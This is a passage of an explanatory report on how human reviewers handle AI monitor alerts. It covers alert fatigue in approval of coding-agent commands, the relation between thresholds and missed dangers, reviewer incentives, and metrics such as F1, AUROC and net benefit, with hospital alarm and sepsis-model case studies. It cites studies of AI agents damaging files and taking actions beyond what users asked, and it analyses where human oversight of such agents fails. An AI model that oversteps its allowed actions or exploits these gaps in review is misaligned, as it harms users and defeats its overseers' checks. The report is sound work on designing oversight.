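The decline among testers looks like alert fatigue, and desensitisation could have caused it. Testers may also have taken 50 harmless prompts as evidence that the next one would be harmless, or they may have been tired or keen to finish after working for longer. The experiment can't separate these causes. Anthropic also doesn't report randomising the length of sessions or the position of the dangerous command. If fast, careless testers tended to answer more prompts, they would be over-represented in the late group, and the rate would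 fall even if nobody became less attentive.

Repetition within a session can explain only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the dangerous command early, the group would have stopped about 17% of these commands instead of 13.6%. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may already have had a habit of approving prompts at work.

The testers had no code of their own at stake, and they knew the company was evaluating them, though not what it was measuring. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing dangerous could happen in a test. Each tester was shown only one planted command, so the results cannot show whether a few people were always careful or most people were occasionally careful.

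The comparison with the classifier is harder to dismiss because the gap is so large. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. However, these figures apply to commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, and Anthropic published them to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

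Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for whole tasks. They are therefore not approving everything by reflex, and general tiredness or indifference cannot explain the 97% approval rate. But users often reject a plan because they want something done differently, so the 39% figure does not show that they would recognise a dangerous plan. Plans are also written for people to read, whereas commands can be hard for even a programmer to interpret.

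Reports from other users suggest how much the wording of prompts matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user approved actions automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge, so even rested and attentive reviewers would make the same mistake. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

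Programmers describe a similar combination of causes. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants said that how closely they checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. These findings rely on self-reports, and someone who approves out of habit may not know it.

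Two recent experiments found serious review failures that are hard to attribute to a long run of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. Some participants reviewed each action separately. Others first wrote rules telling the system to allow, refuse or ask about each type of action, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11.

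Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. The participants with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who judged every action. They mostly chose "ask" and then approved the action when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Yan compared complete designs, so the reason is uncertain. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Designers cannot assume that cutting prompts will by itself make people examine the remaining ones more carefully.

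In the other experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no visible error. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not run the check that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they found defects, and they did not know that their evidence was insufficient. They were actively reviewing the work, so neither ignoring alerts nor being too busy explains what they missed.

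### Why nurses caught dangers that testers approved

In hospitals and software work, people give more attention to alarms and requests that look important. Nurses hurried to lethal-rhythm alarms, Swedish staff kept up with high-severity alarms in noisy hours, and Claude Code users challenged plans far more often than commands. Discounting explains this pattern better than desensitisation, tiredness or workload alone.

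This selective attention worked much better for the nurses than for the software testers. Philadelphia's nurses reached the alarms that mattered in under a minute, on average, even though only one alarm in 235 was actionable. Anthropic's testers approved more than 86% of the planted dangerous commands. Part of the gap must come from motivation, since a nurse is responsible for a real child. But the nurses also had better clues, because they knew their patients and the most dangerous alarms differed from the rest. The dangerous command appeared in the same kind of prompt as dozens of harmless ones, so testers could recognize it only by its text.

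Hasty judgements are also harder to correct in software work. A user who approves a command usually cannot stop it afterwards, whereas a nurse who discounts an alarm can reconsider if it continues, as the Dutch nurses did.

A monitor could give its reviewers some of the clues that nurses have by clearly marking its most serious alerts and explaining what might happen. The mark would have to be reliable. If most alerts carried it, reviewers would have as much reason to discount the marked alerts as the rest. A dangerous case that the monitor wrongly marked as routine would get even less attention than it does today.

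## When more alerts lead to more missed dangers

Lowering a monitor's threshold sends the reviewer more dangerous cases, but also more harmless ones. A reviewer with more cases to check may catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer catches fewer dangerous cases in total, the lower threshold has made the system less safe.

### Monitor and reviewer as one system

The system stops a danger only if the monitor flags it and the reviewer then catches it. If the monitor has miss rate *m* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the dangers that reach them,

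$$\text{system miss rate} = 1-(1-m)\,c$$

The table compares two thresholds for an invented stream of 1,000 cases, 20 of them dangerous. The reviewer's catch rates are invented too.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases flagged | 19 | 16 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Share of flagged dangers the reviewer catches | 40% (tired) | 85% (fresh) |
| Dangers stopped | 7.6 | 13.6 |
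| System miss rate | 62% | 32% |

The high threshold is the better choice whatever the cost ratio, because it stops six more dangers with 363 fewer reviews, even though the monitor itself misses 20% of dangers there and only 5% at the low threshold. The basic threshold rule gives the wrong answer here because it treats the reviewer's performance as fixed. Lowering the threshold flags three more dangers and 360 more harmless cases, or 120 false alarms for each extra danger. Anyone who followed the rule and thought a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore lower it.

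The result depends on how far the catch rate falls. If the reviewer with 419 alerts still caught more than 72% of the dangers, the low threshold would stop more of them.

### The full cost of a false alarm

Suppose a reviewer has *n* alerts, *D* of them dangerous, and catches a share *c*(*n*) of the dangers. One more false alarm takes up the time of one review, and it also lowers the catch rate for all *D* dangers:

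$$\text{full cost} = C_{\text{review}} + [c(n)-c(n+1)] \times D \times C_{\text{miss}}$$

In the example, the catch rate falls by 45 percentage points over 363 extra alerts, or about 0.12 points per alert if it falls evenly. With 16 dangers in the queue, each extra false alarm causes about 0.02 misses, so 50 cause one miss. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 reviews, a false alarm counts as much as 21 reviews instead of one.

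Because the cost of a miss appears in the second term, anything that makes misses costlier makes false alarms costlier too. Escalating one more case is worthwhile only if its probability of danger satisfies

$$p > \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{1}{R} + [c(n)-c(n+1)]\,D\right)$$

where *R* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a review. With *R* at 1,000 and a catch rate of 85%, the threshold is about 2.4%. Without the term for lost attention it would be 0.12%. Even an infinite cost ratio would lower it only to 2.3%, so a high cost ratio alone does not justify a low threshold.

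One more alert does no extra harm if it leaves the catch rate unchanged. This can happen because the reviewer has time to spare, or because the reviewer already approves everything without reading it. In the second case, removing a few alerts wouldn't help. The designers would have to remove enough for the reviewer to start reading again.

Whoever raises an alarm may not be the one who has to investigate it. American banks have to report suspicious transactions, and the government can fine them for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting a harmless customer. In the model that Takáts (2006) presents in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, high fines push banks to report transactions that are less and less suspicious, until investigators learn almost nothing from a report. Takáts noted that fines and reports had both risen in the United States while prosecutions had fallen. He proposed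 lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they would pay for making other reports less useful.

Pressure to escalate does not always lead to more missed dangers. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Those banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections.

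Weather forecasters have a similar problem, because people who have sat through false storm warnings may ignore the next one. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, built a model in which people follow a larger share of warnings when forecasters set a higher threshold for issuing them. If a storm does 100 times as much damage as precautions cost, the usual rule is to warn at a probability of 1%. In one version of the model, people would follow only 40% of warnings at that threshold, compared with 79% at a threshold of 30%. The higher threshold would cut the expected cost by about half.

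That version assumes that forecasters can often be confident. When confident forecasts are rare and people tolerate few false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people act only on near-certain warnings and forecasters can seldom give them. Monitors that look for very rare dangers are probably closer to this case, so a higher threshold won't help much until they get better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones.

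### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan applied the same idea to the approval gate of a coding agent. Of his 125 test actions, he labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Letting through an action that should be blocked carried 50 times the penalty of escalating a safe one, and letting through one that needed approval carried five times the penalty. The monitor, which combined fixed rules with a language model's risk scores, could catch every danger only by escalating nearly all the safe actions. With these penalties, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

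That calculation assumed a perfect reviewer. Turan then simulated a reviewer who catches every danger in the first *C* reviews, but whose catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that both the monitor and the reviewer missed.

| Reviews before fatigue starts (*C*) | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
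|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that he assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the result depends on that curve. If the reviewer caught the same share of dangers regardless of the number of alerts, escalating more dangers would stop more of them, and the safest policy under his formula would again be to escalate everything. The rates of 64% to 72% are also not targets for real systems, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas nearly all of a working agent's actions are harmless.

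The assumed curve is also steep, with the simulated reviewer going from catching every danger to catching one in five within 40 reviews. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings. With those two catch rates, the high and low thresholds in the invented example would each stop about 12.5 dangers. The high threshold would still require 363 fewer reviews, but it would no longer be clearly safer.

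The decline among Anthropic's testers was proportionally much larger, though the number of prompts may not have caused all of it. To know whether it is escalating too much, a team has to measure its own reviewers.

### Assigning cases by workload and capacity

If reviewers do tire, a system could take their workload into account when it decides what to send them. Zhang and colleagues built such a system, called FALCON, for sorting images. At each step it either classifies an image itself or passes it to a person, and it counts how many the person has already handled. The person is simulated, and their accuracy rises slightly during a warm-up and then declines.

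The table compares FALCON with the best of four earlier methods, most of which assume that a person's accuracy never changes. Each score is the accuracy on a set of photographs in 100 categories, averaged over every possible division of work between the AI and the person.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 |
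| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON helps most when fatigue is severe and hardly at all when it is absent. The scores above are for methods trained on the same kind of fatigue they were tested on, but FALCON also outperformed the other methods on fatigue patterns it had not trained on. It counts all mistakes equally, so a designer would have to add a cost ratio before using it to detect dangers. The simulated people recover only between sessions, so we can't tell from the results whether a short break would help as much as sending them fewer cases.

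A team may also run out of review capacity even when no one is tired. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, divided fraud alerts among nine simulated analysts and a classifier, each with a fixed quota. Their method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly, then divides the cases to minimize expected cost. In the main setting, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer.

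DeCCaF, a method for routing cases to analysts, lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and beat an earlier one in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where a miss cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm and there were fewer alerts, it did no better than assigning cases at random. Its estimates of which analysts would be right were unreliable at that cost ratio. DeCCaF accounts for analysts' limited capacity but not for fatigue, since the simulated analysts did not become less accurate with more work.

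### Waiting in the queue

An alert that waits too long for a reviewer can have the same result as a miss, even if the reviewer is rested and makes no mistakes. Waiting times grow much faster than the number of alerts. Suppose one reviewer takes five minutes per case on average, with random variation in both review times and arrivals. At six alerts an hour, the average time from alert to decision is 10 minutes. At nine it is 20 minutes, and at 11 it is an hour. In the Boston sepsis data, the median useful warning came two hours before onset, so an hour's wait would use up half of that time.

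In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) work out how the threshold for escalating a case should change as the review queue grows. The system should escalate a case only if the expected cost of leaving it to the AI is at least the reviewer's fee plus the cost of making the queue one case longer. The cost of lengthening the queue rises as cases pile up, so the threshold should rise too. When the queue is long, the system may therefore leave the AI to handle a case that it would have sent to a reviewer if the queue were short.

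The AI can also become less accurate, for instance when fraudsters adopt a new method. Wang and Rachev show that the threshold should then fall if the added risk outweighs the extra crowding. But no threshold is enough if cases too risky to leave to the AI arrive faster on average than the team can review them. The organisation then has to accept more risk, hire more reviewers or take on fewer cases.

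In one simulation, a team of five reviewers faced more cases than it could review. A threshold that adapted to both the queue and the AI's accuracy led to a 55% lower cost than a fixed threshold. That comparison overstates the benefit of adapting, because the fixed threshold left the reviewers almost idle, with an average of only 0.22 cases waiting or under review. A lower fixed threshold would probably have closed much of the gap. A threshold that adapted only to the queue provides a fairer comparison. Its cost was only 4% higher than that of the full policy, although its rate of severe errors was 4.7%, compared with 2.5%. The simulated reviewers never tired or made mistakes, so these results exclude any harm that a long queue may do to reviewers' judgement.

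### Paying people to stay alert

Reviewers may also stop checking carefully because it so rarely makes a difference. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI makes fewer errors. An employer may then rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, presents a model in which a better algorithm can similarly lead to worse combined results because people put in less effort.

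Suppose that properly checking an AI's answer takes effort worth 10 cents to a reviewer, who earns a bonus for each correct final answer. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking raises the chance of a bonus by up to ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $1 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in 1,000, the bonus must be at least $100, and the employer pays it on nearly every case. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that even under more elaborate schemes that reward only accuracy, the required pay rises without limit as errors become rarer, though it may rise more slowly.

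People who review alerts have the same weak incentive when most alerts are false. In the invented example, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 95% of the time at the low threshold and 71% of the time at the high one. Employers who judge reviewers by overall accuracy therefore reward inattention, and they reward it more when the threshold is lower.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the ordinary cases and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If 2% of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is $5, a reviewer earns an average of 10 cents for each case checked, however rare the AI's real errors are. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted cases, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors the AI has made before. Their proof assumes that reviewers weigh effort against pay. The required bonus may be smaller where reviewers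 also care about the outcome, as a nurse does when checking on a patient.

### Reducing the load on reviewers

Paying reviewers to look harder does not give them more time, so several remedies aim to reduce the number of alerts they receive. The remedy with the most direct quantitative evidence is a second-stage filter, which checks the monitor's alerts before a person sees them. The filter will discard some alerts about real dangers, so it helps only if the reviewer's catch rate rises by a larger proportion than the share of real dangers it discards.

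According to Anthropic's published error rates for its command classifier, the second stage lowers the share of dangerous commands flagged from 93.4% to 83% and removes about 95% of the false alarms. If a person reviewed every flag, the filtered alerts would stop more dangers than the unfiltered ones if the person's catch rate was more than a ninth lower with the unfiltered alerts, for example below 75% instead of 85%. The filter would then be better no matter how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If the catch rate were the same with both sets of alerts, the unfiltered ones would be better when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. Anthropic measured the classifier's error rates, but the improvement in the reviewer's catch rate is still an assumption.

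A filter depends on how well a system picks out the cases it is likely to get wrong, which overall accuracy does not measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems' accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Graded alarms keep the doubtful alerts but mark them as less urgent. In the invented example, the monitor could label the 56 highest-scoring alerts urgent and the other 363 routine. A reviewer who took the urgent ones first, while fresh, would stop 13.6 dangers. If the reviewer then caught only a fifth of the three dangers among the routine alerts, the total would rise to 14.2, more than either threshold achieves alone. Catching those extra 0.6 dangers would take 363 reviews, so the routine alerts are worth reading only if preventing one miss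 is worth more than about 600 reviews.

The hospital studies indirectly support grading alerts, since nurses and emergency staff responded much faster to the alarms marked as most serious. Roulston and Smith argue that a forecaster who gives a probability lets each user decide when to act, and doesn't have to guess how many false alarms everyone will tolerate. But users then need to know their own thresholds, which is hard for someone handling dozens of alerts an hour.

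An alert budget limits how many cases a reviewer receives. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that designers should choose the budget and the threshold together, because a 1% false-alarm rate produces one false alarm in 100 harmless actions but 10,000 in a million. It cites a 2025 result in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more than reviewing everything, at the same false-alarm rate. This supports reviewing selectively when attention is limited, but it does not show how large the budget should be. A budget can also hide a staff shortage. If dangerous cases suddenly increase, a fixed limit means the excess will be missed unless someone counts the cases it excluded.

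Bundling, which asks a reviewer to decide on several related cases at once, has weaker support. It makes sense for repeated alerts about the same problem, probably including the reminders that doctors kept dismissing. It can also reveal a danger that is spread across several harmless-looking steps. But a reviewer who approves a bundle of ten commands after a quick look lets through any dangerous one among them. Yan's experiment with user-written rules did not test bundling, but it suggests that reducing the number of decisions does not necessarily improve them.

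A team can test any of these remedies by measuring the catch rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers cases with known correct outcomes and checking what they catch under their normal load. For past cases, it suggests having someone with enough time and resources determine the right answer. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's load, using measures such as approvals per hour and time spent on each case to help set the limit.

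Large effects are easy to detect this way. About 30 planted dangers at each workload would distinguish a catch rate of 85% from one of 40%. Distinguishing 85% from 80% would take around 900 at each workload, which few teams could plant without changing the work. Reviewers who see 20 planted dangers for every real one have more reason to stay alert than those who see only real ones. If the team stops planting cases after the test, the catch rate it measured may not last.

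## Measuring a monitor when the two errors cost different amounts

A team that knows how well its reviewers perform still has to decide which monitor to give them. The scores researchers report most often are a poor basis for that choice when a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

### Accuracy, F1 and the area under the curve

The table compares two monitors on the invented stream of 100,000 events, 100 of them dangerous. The broad monitor is the one described earlier, and the strict monitor raises far fewer alerts. Each false alarm counts as one unit of cost.

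| | Broad monitor | Strict monitor | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total cost at a cost ratio of 100 | 5,995 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
| Total cost at a cost ratio of 1,000 | 14,995 | 50,050 | 100,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a monitor gets right. Having no monitor is as accurate as using the strict one and more accurate than using the broad one, because nearly all the events are harmless. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* likewise warns that, in screening for rare conditions, a model that puts every patient in the majority class is highly accurate but has no clinical value.

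F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the harmless cases that a monitor correctly ignores. It combines precision with the share of dangers caught. If *TP* is the number of true alerts, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

A miss and a false alarm add the same amount to the denominator of F1. The strict monitor's F1 is 14 times the broad one's, but if a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the strict monitor's errors cost more than three times as much as the broad one's. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found a similar reversal in a cancer-detection scenario. They favoured the test that caught the most cancers because a missed cancer can be fatal, but F1 was highest for a test that raised fewer false alarms.

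Tuning a monitor to maximise F1 also implicitly sets a cost ratio that the team didn't choose. Escalating one more case raises F1 if the case's probability of danger is more than half the current F1. That threshold is 1.7% for the broad monitor, which is right for a cost ratio of about 57, and 25% for the strict monitor, which is right for a ratio of 3. The implied ratio therefore falls as F1 rises, even though the harm from a missed danger stays the same.

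The ROC curve plots the share of dangers caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, so the area under it, or AUROC, does not depend on any one threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful for checking whether the scores contain any information. But in the invented stream, a false-alarm rate of 10% would mean almost 10,000 false alarms. Few teams could review that many, yet nine tenths of the curve's horizontal range covers even higher rates. Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at false-alarm rates below 10%.

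AUROC also ignores the base rate. When Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model, its AUROC was 0.92 at MetroHealth and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. At thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients at each site, 20% of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, and 26% of Oregon's. MetroHealth's alerts were less reliable despite its higher AUROC because sepsis was less than a third as common there. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which studies a sepsis warning system at NewYork-Presbyterian, notes that AUROC is still the main measure for such systems despite its known limitations.

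Giving the two error *rates* equal weight also assumes a cost ratio. The Youden index, which is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate, weights them equally. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) classes it as a measure of accuracy rather than usefulness. If one event in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 100,000 events one percentage point of miss rate is one missed danger, and one point of false-alarm rate is 999 false alarms. The index therefore gives one miss the same weight as 999 false alarms.

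### Measures that take account of costs or workload

Expected cost is the most direct measure. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m*, false-alarm rate *f* and cost ratio *R*, the cost per case, in units of one false alarm, is

$$\text{expected cost} = b\,m\,R + (1-b)\,f$$

The obvious weakness of this measure is that someone has to supply *R*. It also treats every miss as equally bad, and every false alarm as equally bad no matter how many came before it. Because it depends on the base rate, it can't show whether a monitor works better at one hospital than at another with sicker patients.

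F-beta adjusts F1 by giving misses a weight of β²:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP+\beta^2\,FN+FP}$$

Assel and Vickers report that nearly all applications leave β at 1, which makes F-beta the same as F1. Setting β² to the cost ratio can still rank the wrong monitor first. With both at 100, the broad monitor scores 0.60 and the strict one 0.50, although the strict monitor has the lower total cost. This happens because F-beta ranks monitors by their weighted errors *per danger caught*, while the team's cost depends on the total weighted errors.

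Where reviewers' time is the main limit, a team can compare monitors by their miss rate at a fixed number of alerts per day. If reviewers can read *K* alerts,

$$\text{miss rate at } K = 1-\frac{\text{dangerous cases among the } K \text{ alerts read}}{\text{all dangerous cases}}$$

Comparing monitors by their miss rate at *K*, the number of alerts reviewers can read, can reverse their ranking. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the first stage of Anthropic's command classifier flags about 8,585 of every 100,000 commands and misses 7% of the dangerous ones. The full pipeline flags about 483 and misses 17%. Suppose 100,000 commands arrive in a day and reviewers can read 500 alerts. The first stage gives only a yes or no, so reviewers would have to pick 500 of its alerts at random. They would see about five of the 100 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 95%, against 17% for the full pipeline.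 The measure's weakness is that it treats the number of reviewers as fixed. If traffic doubles, the miss rate at *K* rises even though the monitor is no worse, and the measure can't show whether another reviewer would be worth the salary.

Alerts per true case is the inverse of precision:

$$\text{alerts per true case} = \frac{TP+FP}{TP}$$

The broad monitor raises 56.5 alerts for each danger it catches, and the strict one raises two. Staff can easily understand this ratio, but it depends heavily on what counts as a true case. For the same sepsis model at the same thresholds, Wong and colleagues found 21 to 35 alerts per true case if sepsis had to follow within 12 hours, and four to eight if it could follow at any time during the stay. The ratio also leaves out misses, so a monitor that raised only one alert all year would score perfectly if that alert was correct.

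### Net benefit

Net benefit puts true alerts and false alarms on one scale. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* credits the method to Vickers and Elkin, who introduced it in 2006 because the usual statistical measures did not show clinical value and a full decision analysis was too unwieldy for routine use. The formula itself is much older. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* traces it to Peirce in 1884. With *N* cases and a threshold *t*,

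$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The threshold stands for the cost ratio. At a threshold of 1%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 99, the formula deducts 1/99 of a caught danger for each false alarm. For the broad monitor at that threshold,

$$\frac{90}{100{,}000}-\frac{4{,}995}{100{,}000}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx +0.0004$$

At a threshold of 2%, where a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the same alerts give a net benefit of about −0.0001. The first result is worth as much as catching 40 dangers in 100,000 events with no false alarms, and the second is as bad as adding 12 misses. The results differ only because the monitor's owner gives a miss a different weight. Net benefit is positive whenever precision is higher than the threshold, and this monitor's precision, 1.8%, lies between the two thresholds.

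The broad monitor's alerts are fixed in this example. If it gave a calibrated probability for each event, its owner could raise the cut-off to 2%, discard the weakest alerts and avoid the negative result. Decision curve analysis uses each threshold in a plausible range as the cut-off and plots the resulting net benefit beside that of escalating everything and escalating nothing. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) point out in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* that researchers can draw such a curve from a dataset without outside figures on costs or preferences, but someone still has to decide which part of the curve applies.

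Net benefit values are hard to interpret. According to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, net benefit has no lower limit, and its maximum equals the base rate. The maximum in this stream is 0.001, so a value of 0.0004 is 40% of the maximum, even though it looks negligible. A positive value means only that the monitor is better than nothing. At a threshold of 1%, the strict monitor has a higher net benefit, about 0.0005.

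The formula counts every true alert at full value, as though reviewers always stopped the danger. At the 1% threshold, the broad monitor's net benefit turns negative if reviewers stop fewer than 56% of the dangers it flags. An evaluation of the whole system should therefore count the dangers stopped instead of the dangers flagged.

### Two contests that scored misses more heavily

In 2015, PhysioNet, which publishes medical recordings for research, and the conference Computing in Cardiology ran a contest on false alarms in intensive care. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, describe how 38 teams wrote programs to sort true alarms from false ones. Every alarm was for a life-threatening heart rhythm. With *TN* as the number of false alarms correctly silenced, the score was

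$$\text{score}=\frac{100\,(TP+TN)}{TP+TN+FP+5\,FN}$$

The best program that had to decide immediately kept 92% of the true alarms and silenced 88% of the false ones, for a score of 81.4. With another 30 seconds of data, a different team's program kept 99% and silenced 80%, scoring 85.0. Clifford and colleagues call it debatable whether that delay would be acceptable in a hospital, since it would also apply to alarms for a stopped heart.

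The organisers wanted to penalise missed emergencies "especially harshly", but the penalty is weaker than it looks. The score is a ratio with misses in its denominator, so one more miss lowers it by as much as 1 + 4*S* more false alarms, where *S* is the current score as a fraction. That is about 4.3 false alarms for the winning program and fewer than 3 for the simple example programs the organisers supplied. The test set held 157 true alarms and 343 false ones. A program that silenced every alarm would have scored 30 and one that left them all on would have scored 31, although no hospital would consider the two nearly equal.

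Even a full weight of five is low for a stopped heart, because it justifies silencing any alarm with less than a one-in-six chance of being real. The contest also used only alarms that had already sounded, so a program could score 100 without finding any emergencies the bedside monitor had missed.

The 2019 sepsis contest had a more elaborate rule, which also scored the timing of each warning. Programs made a yes-or-no prediction for each hour of a patient's stay in intensive care. As Reyna and colleagues set it out, each prediction gained or lost points, and the organisers scaled the total to give a utility score. If *P* is a program's total, *B* the best possible total and *Z* the total for a program that never predicts sepsis,

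$$\text{utility}=\frac{P-Z}{B-Z}$$

An alert six hours before the onset of sepsis earned a program 1 point. Not alerting for a septic patient carried no penalty until six hours before onset, after which the hourly penalty grew to a maximum of 2 points. Each hour of false alarm lost the program 0.05 points. The totals were scaled so that a perfect program would score 1 and one that never predicted sepsis would score 0.

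With these values, the cost ratio changes over time. Six hours before onset, alerting is worth 1 point more than silence, which equals the penalty for 20 hours of false alarms. Three hours after onset, the last hour when an alert can earn credit, the difference is 2 points, or 40 hours. The corresponding threshold falls from about 5% to 2.4%. *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, 2019) proves that maximising this kind of utility is equivalent to minimising a weighted count of errors, so the rule is a form of expected cost with weights that vary by hour.

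Teams had training data from two hospital systems but not from a third. *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) notes that the five highest-scoring teams all had negative utility at the third, so a program that never raised an alert would have scored higher there. This was hard to see from AUROC. Reyna and colleagues found that programs with a high AUROC at the first two systems also tended to have one at the third, with rank correlations of about 0.94, where 1 is an identical ranking and 0 is no relation. The same correlations for utility were close to zero. At the third system, AUROC and utility were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

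The organisers' scoring rule deducts points for each hour of a false alarm, so a program that wrongly flags a patient for two days loses 2.4 points, more than it could lose for any single hour of missed sepsis. If a nurse checks that patient once and then mutes the alarm, the real burden is much smaller. Reyna and colleagues chose the values to reflect broad clinical realities, and say that a hospital can substitute its own.

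### Five years of testing Epic's sepsis model

Researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using its first version. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model alerted on 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the septic patients, or 67%. Its AUROC was 0.63. A hospital can usually trade misses for false alarms by moving the alert threshold, but this model produced many of both.

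The Michigan team also asked whether the alerts would have told doctors anything new. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. If all 843 count as successes, alerting is better than doing nothing when a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. If only the 183 count and the other 660 are treated as false alarms, the ratio has to be above 37. The second calculation is harsh, since an alert can still be useful after treatment has begun, but it is closer to what a hospital gains by installing the software.

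Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. One of the researchers replied in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, was imprecise.

A later Michigan study found that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when tested on data collected before septic patients had received any tests or treatment (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The model had apparently been inferring doctors' suspicions from the tests and drugs they ordered. An evaluation that includes predictions made after those orders gives a monitor credit for what the doctors had already noticed.

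Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in four health systems. They set each version to catch 60% of septic patients, so the miss rates were equal and the false alarms could be compared fairly. Between 7% and 14% of the first version's alerts were real, compared with 13% to 26% of the second's.

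The second version also did much better at making predictions before doctors acted. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUROC range fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. The study did not measure the model's effect on patients, so whether it saves lives is unknown. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

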